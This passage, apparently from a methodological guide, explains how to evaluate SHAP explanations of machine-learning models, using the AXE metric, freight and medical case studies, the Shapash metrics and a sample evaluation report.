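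Suppose a model uses only fever to make its predictions, and that 80% of patients who cough have a fever while 80% of those who don't cough have no fever. If an explanation ranks fever first, each patient's neighbours on that feature have the same fever status as the patient, and the explanation gets an AXE score of 1. If it ranks cough first, a large group of neighbours matches the model's prediction for 80% of patients, and the score is 0.8.

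Rawal and colleagues tested AXE against the attack described earlier, in which a model discriminates only on realistic rows. They built ten such models from data on credit, reoffending and local crime rates. Each model used only race or gender on realistic rows and harmless features on other rows. They then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others naming a harmless one, and checked which kind got the better AXE score.

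AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. PGI failed to do so in three, and a companion score that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven. For the credit model built to fool SHAP, AXE scored the correct explanation 0.99 and the misleading one 0.69. This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack. But each model relied on a single feature on real rows, which suits a test of one top feature, and the explanations were handwritten and simpler than real SHAP output.

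AXE's main weakness is that a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If blood tests A and B agree for every patient and the model uses only A, an explanation that lists B as the top feature gets a perfect score, although interventional SHAP would correctly give B a value of zero. AXE also ignores the sign and size of SHAP values once it has chosen the top n features. With n = 1, it can miss interactions. For example, if a prediction is the product of two features that are each −1 or 1, neither feature alone predicts it better than chance.

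The published algorithm doesn't exclude the row being explained from its search for neighbours. With k = 1 and no tied values, every row would be its own nearest neighbour and any explanation would score 1, so the evaluator should leave that row out. Rare predictions can also inflate the score. If a model predicts default for 5% of borrowers, always guessing "no default" matches the model 95% of the time. The evaluator can allow for this by scoring randomly chosen features the same way and reporting how much higher the explanation scores.

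## Carrying out and reporting a full evaluation

The checks work best in a fixed order because the same result can have several causes. If two retrained models rank their features differently, the cause may be the retraining, a new background sample or a different set of patients. An evaluator who has already tested the background and kept the patients the same can rule out the last two.

### The order of work

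The evaluator first fixes the settings, since changing any of them can change the SHAP values even when the model stays the same. The evaluator then checks the model's predictive performance, because a model that has learned nothing useful may still produce a ranking that passes some of the later checks.

One split of the data may not be enough to measure performance. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five models to sort 615 people into healthy donors and three stages of liver disease. On a single held-out split, logistic regression had the best macro-F1 (the mean F1 score across the four groups), at 0.790. Under five-fold cross-validation, its average fell to 0.598, the lowest of the five. The held-out split had only four patients with fibrosis, so classifying one or two of them differently could change the score considerably.

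The third step tests the computation, using the sum check, the other tests of faithfulness and repeated runs with new background rows. It comes before retraining because any noise in the computation also appears in the retraining results. Fixing the explainer's seed may not remove this noise. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed had no effect on which feature sets it sampled when it could not try them all. Running exactly the same command twice would reveal the problem. Exact TreeSHAP avoids this noise and is fast. In Alalawi's tests, TreeSHAP took at most 0.37 seconds to explain predictions for 50 people with each tree ensemble, while KernelSHAP took 102 seconds with a support vector machine.

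The evaluator then retrains the model repeatedly, each time explaining the same rows against the same background. On breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 162 of 435 feature pairs were unstable when they split the data anew for each seed, but only 102 when they kept the split fixed. They attribute the difference to the changing test rows, although the training rows had also changed.

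The pairwise test of the ranking uses the gaps from the retrained models. If these models are trained on resampled rows, adding more of them shrinks the test's standard error without adding any patients, so with enough models almost any gap passes. The range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps is a better guide to whether the order would hold for new patients. Some rankings are clear even with correlated features. In data on 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, and all three had a Z above 36.

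The direction check comes after the ranking check because the SHAP values of unimportant features cross zero easily, so their signs mean little. The comparison with domain knowledge comes last because a convincing story makes it tempting to skip the other checks, but the experts should still record their expectations at the start.

### The freight study from start to finish

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief carried out most of these steps. They used 5,964 records of medical shipments to predict whether each went by air rather than by truck or ship. Four of the 47 features were numbers: quantity, value, unit price and weight. The other 43 were yes-or-no indicators for 38 destination countries and five product groups. Before training, they removed freight cost and pack price, which nearly revealed the mode of transport.

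They explained six trained models with KernelSHAP, using 25 background points made by K-means, 400 feature sets and 100 test shipments per seed. Each shipment required 10,000 model evaluations, and the whole analysis took 120 million. To test their code, they compared its output for logistic regression with the exact formula for a linear model, and the error was below 0.000005.

That check shows the code works, but it can't measure the sampling error for tree ensembles. KernelSHAP fits a linear equation to the sampled feature sets. When the model is linear, the equation fits perfectly whichever sets KernelSHAP samples. When the model is a tree ensemble with interactions, some sampling error remains, which TreeSHAP would have removed for the two ensembles in the study. The K-means background is also a concern because it can make explanations repeatable without making them match the full-data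 result.

The models predicted well. Across 100 random splits, the random forest averaged 86.8% accuracy and gradient boosting 86.7%, compared with 83.3% to 85.0% for logistic regression and three neural networks. Always predicting air would score 75.8%, so Balfaqih and Arief also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes. The forest's balanced accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 50% for always predicting air.

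Stability under retraining was measured with 20 seeds, which give 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of rankings for each model. The average Spearman correlation over all 47 features was 0.917 for logistic regression and 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. On the top five features alone, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the forest, but only 0.38 for the baseline neural network.

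Balfaqih and Arief attribute the ensembles' lower correlations to the many features with almost no importance. Spearman correlation counts a swap between the 40th and 41st features as heavily as one between the first and second. Suppose the top 18 features kept exactly the same order in every run and the other 29 fell into a random order each time. The average correlation would be

$$1 - \frac{29\,(29^2-1)}{47\,(47^2-1)} \approx 0.77$$

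This is within the range for the tree ensembles, although nothing important to a reader has changed. Fourteen of the countries had fewer than 20 shipments each, so a tree might split on one of them in one run but not in the next.

The top-five scores are easier to interpret as counts. Two lists that share four of their five features have a similarity of 0.67. An average of 0.80 could therefore mean that 40% of the pairs matched completely and the rest differed by one feature.

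These figures don't isolate the effect of retraining, because each seed also brought a new split, so the training rows, the explained shipments and the background could all change together. The 0.80 may therefore understate how stable the ensembles' top features are. The 190 pairs also come from only 20 runs, and one unusual run affects 19 pairs, so the spread across pairs is not equivalent to the spread across 190 separate experiments.

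### Accurate models with different explanations

Balfaqih and Arief next averaged each model's importances over the 20 seeds and compared all 15 pairs of the six models. Correlations between the full rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, partly because most features had little importance in every model. But the mean Jaccard similarity of the top five features was only 0.44, about the value for two lists that share three features. One pair shared a single feature and scored 0.11. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on destinations and product groups, while the ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value.

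Disagreement like this doesn't show that any explanation is wrong, because each one describes a different model. Suppose that mid-sized shipments usually go by air, while very small and very large ones go by truck or ship. A tree can represent this with two splits on quantity. Logistic regression can give quantity an effect in only one direction, so it may rely instead on countries that order mid-sized shipments. Quantity would then correctly rank high for the tree and low for the regression.

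A deletion test supports this interpretation, though not conclusively. Replacing a model's top five SHAP features with their training averages changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, against 4.7 for five random features. Averages are unrealistic for yes-or-no features, so Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn from the training data and got 19.3 points against 5.9. They conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. But random features are an easy comparison when most of the 47 hardly matter. Deleting a different model's top five features would be a more informative comparison. If deleting a model's own top five changed its predictions more than deleting the other model's top five, that would be direct evidence that the two models rely on different features.

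Splitting the country variable into 38 indicators also makes the lists harder to compare, because these indicators can take several of the top five places in one model and none in another. Summing their SHAP values for each shipment would show how much each model relies on destination as a whole.

Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act on features that rank at the top in every model, such as quantity and the indicator for Nigeria, and to treat a feature that ranks at the top in only one as a hypothesis. This is a cautious rule for learning about freight, but it can't protect against a fault in the data used by all the models.

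The last steps examined the direction of effects and whether domain knowledge could explain them. In the random forest, a shipment's destination lowered the predicted probability of air freight by 0.27 on average for Zambia and raised it by 0.21 for Nigeria. These directions were stable, as recalculating ten countries' averages with 20 seeds instead of five changed none of them by more than 0.01. Access to a port did not explain the pattern, because landlocked and coastal countries did not differ significantly. Balfaqih and Arief then suggested that established road corridors in southern Africa favour trucks. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the dataset has no information about roads to test it.

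### Three medical studies

Rank audits, cross-checks and comparisons between models detect different faults, as three medical studies from 2026 illustrate.

*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* followed 88 patients after hip fracture surgery. The study trained a random forest and XGBoost on 50 cross-validation folds for each of three outcomes and recorded how often each feature ranked in the top five. For recovery of daily activities, haemoglobin and age ranked in the top five in at least 86% of folds for both models. Platelet count did in 90% of folds for XGBoost but only 32% for the random forest.

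The audit can find features whose rank depends on which patients are in the training data, but it can't show that a stable feature predicts recovery. The tree models' average AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.67 and were lowest for pain relief, yet the researchers reported that the same four features dominated the pain models across folds. Trees tend to favour features with many distinct values, and 11 of the 21 features had many. If a model always ranked those 11 at the top in random order, each would reach the top five in 45% of folds even if none of them predicted the outcome. Repeating the audit with shuffled outcomes would give a better baseline.

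The training sets also overlap. Any two share at least about three quarters of their patients, so the ranks look more stable than they would with new patients. The researchers corrected their comparison of AUCs for this overlap but don't describe doing so for the ranks. Some features were also nearly tied, such as the top three in the forest's ranking for daily activities, which had importances of 0.038, 0.037 and 0.037.

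Two effects ran in surprising directions. Patients with cardiovascular disease had a higher predicted chance of regaining hip function, and lower bone density was associated with more pain relief. The first at least matches the data, since 10 of the 16 patients with cardiovascular disease improved, compared with 13 of the other 72. The researchers suggest closer monitoring or medication as possible reasons. They also acknowledge that the sample is small, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

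In their study of 225 women with endometrial cancer, Akaydın Gültürk and Genç instead compared the SHAP ranking with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients. When measured on unseen patients, permutation importance can reveal a feature that changes predictions without improving them, but no unseen patients remained after the tree models were refitted. Their clinical model also had only three features, so even two unrelated rankings would have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly.

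Permutation importance also can't settle the order of collinear features. In the earlier model that computed risk as 8A + 2B from two matching blood tests, SHAP and permutation importance would both rank A first, although an equally accurate model gives B more weight. Caraker and colleagues report that 97% of the pairs with unstable SHAP rankings were also unstable under permutation importance, but most of this overlap would occur by chance because permutation importance was unstable for 91% of all pairs.

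The more useful checks in the endometrial study were of performance and the source of the data. The inflammatory blood markers had an AUC of 0.533, and about a quarter of the shuffles of the outcomes gave an AUC at least as high. The clinical features (age, albumin and the tumour marker CA-125) had an AUC of 0.687, but only 0.390 among women with endometrioid tumours, the most common type. Nearly all the other tumours were high-grade, and women with them were about ten years older on average. Age, which had the highest SHAP importance, may therefore have helped the model distinguish tumour types rather than grades.

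An earlier version of the model had a fault that was even harder to spot. A laboratory test ranked high, and Akaydın Gültürk and Genç describe the ranking as "coherent, stable across resampling, and consistent with clinical expectation". They discovered the mistake only when they checked the source coding and found that the value they had read as a negative result meant that nobody had requested the test. Doctors had requested it less often when the tumour was clearly not endometrioid.

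In the hepatitis study, Alalawi compared SHAP rankings of 12 features across five models. The random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM agreed closely, with Spearman correlations of 0.923 to 0.958. Their correlations with logistic regression and the support vector machine were only 0.517 to 0.643. The models agreed better on the top five features. The three tree ensembles had the same five, and every other pair of models shared four of five, a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. In the freight study, by contrast, the full rankings agreed better than the top fives, so a comparison of models needs both measures.

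This check can identify findings that depend on one type of model. Alalawi fixed the models' settings so that any differences in ranking would come from the type of model. But Alalawi used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP, with 30 K-means background points, for the other two models, so the explainer could also account for some of the differences. Using interventional TreeSHAP for the ensembles, with the same background and probability output for all five models, would separate these causes. The comparison also used only one training set and 50 test rows, so it can't show whether the rankings would change with retraining.

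### The Shapash metrics

An evaluator may come across three measures with familiar names in Shapash, a Python library for explaining models. Shapash's *Building confidence on explainability methods* demonstrates them on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

Consistency is the average distance between the explanations that different methods give for the same rows. In the tutorial, SHAP is closer to ACV, another attribution method, than to LIME. A large distance is a reason to examine the methods' assumptions, but it doesn't show which method is better. Even two versions of SHAP can differ for good reasons. The example code runs TreeSHAP without background data and KernelSHAP with ten K-means points, so they may be computing different quantities. The code also switches off SHAP's automatic sum check, which an evaluator should leave on.

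The evaluator measures stability by how much each feature's SHAP values vary among neighbours, which are rows with similar features and similar predictions. Sex, title and passenger class were important and fairly stable, while fare and port of embarkation were less stable. Among one passenger's close neighbours, the port raised the prediction for some and lowered it for others. That could be correct if the neighbours boarded at different ports. SHAP values can also change sharply when the prediction doesn't, as in the earlier fever threshold example, so the evaluator should look at the neighbours' actual feature values before calling an explanation unreliable.

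Compactness, which Shapash calls "compacity", measures how few features are needed to come close to the model's output. If a patient's SHAP values are 30, 25, 3 and 2, the top two make up 92% of the total. In the Titanic example, four features reached 90% for 94% of passengers. This shows whether a short explanation leaves much out, but not whether it is correct. If blood tests A and B always give the same value, a model that computes 10A needs one feature and a model that computes 5A + 5B needs two, although they make the same predictions.

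### Result patterns and next steps

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ranking, but the model predicts no better than chance | Overfitting; a preference for features with many values | Stop, and do not interpret the ranking |
| Explanations of one model change between runs | Too few background rows; sampled feature sets | Use exact TreeSHAP and more background rows |
| Stable top features, but an unstable full ranking | Many features with almost no importance | Report the top features and leave the rest unordered |
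| Plausible but unstable | Collinear features; too few patients | Test the pairs, then report ties or group totals |
| Stable but implausible | Treatment effects or coding errors in the data; a mistaken expert belief | Check faithfulness, then ask how people collected the data |
| Stable and plausible | A real relationship; leakage or a fault that matches expectations | Trace the top features to their source records and test on data from elsewhere |
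| Accurate models disagree | Different learned rules; different explainer settings | Use common settings, then explain the model that is in use |
| Stable importance, but a changing direction | Collinear features; interactions; a weak effect | Compare signed SHAP values row by row |

### A sample report

The report below describes an imaginary XGBoost model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

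> The model uses 24 features. The evaluators trained it on 6,000 patients and tested it on 1,500 others, where its AUC was 0.74 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.77). They calculated SHAP values for all the test patients with interventional TreeSHAP (shap 0.52.0), using probability output and 1,000 random training rows as background (seed 7). The values passed the sum check, and five new background samples changed no leading feature's global importance by more than 3%. The evaluators then trained 50 more models on random resamples of the training rows, keeping the settings, background and test patients the same. The AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.75. Number of previous admissions ranked first in all 50 models, and age ranked second in 48. Creatinine and urea tied for third place. Creatinine ranked higher in 28 of the 50 models, and the middle 95% of the gaps in importance ran from −0.013 to 0.015. The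 order of the features below sixth place is too uncertain to report. Predicted risk rose with previous admissions in every model, and it was higher for both low and high sodium. Before seeing any results, two doctors agreed on five features they expected to matter. Three were in the model's top five, whereas five features chosen at random would include about one. The evaluators did not test the model at another hospital, trace every feature to its source records, or test whether changing any of these features would prevent a return to hospital.
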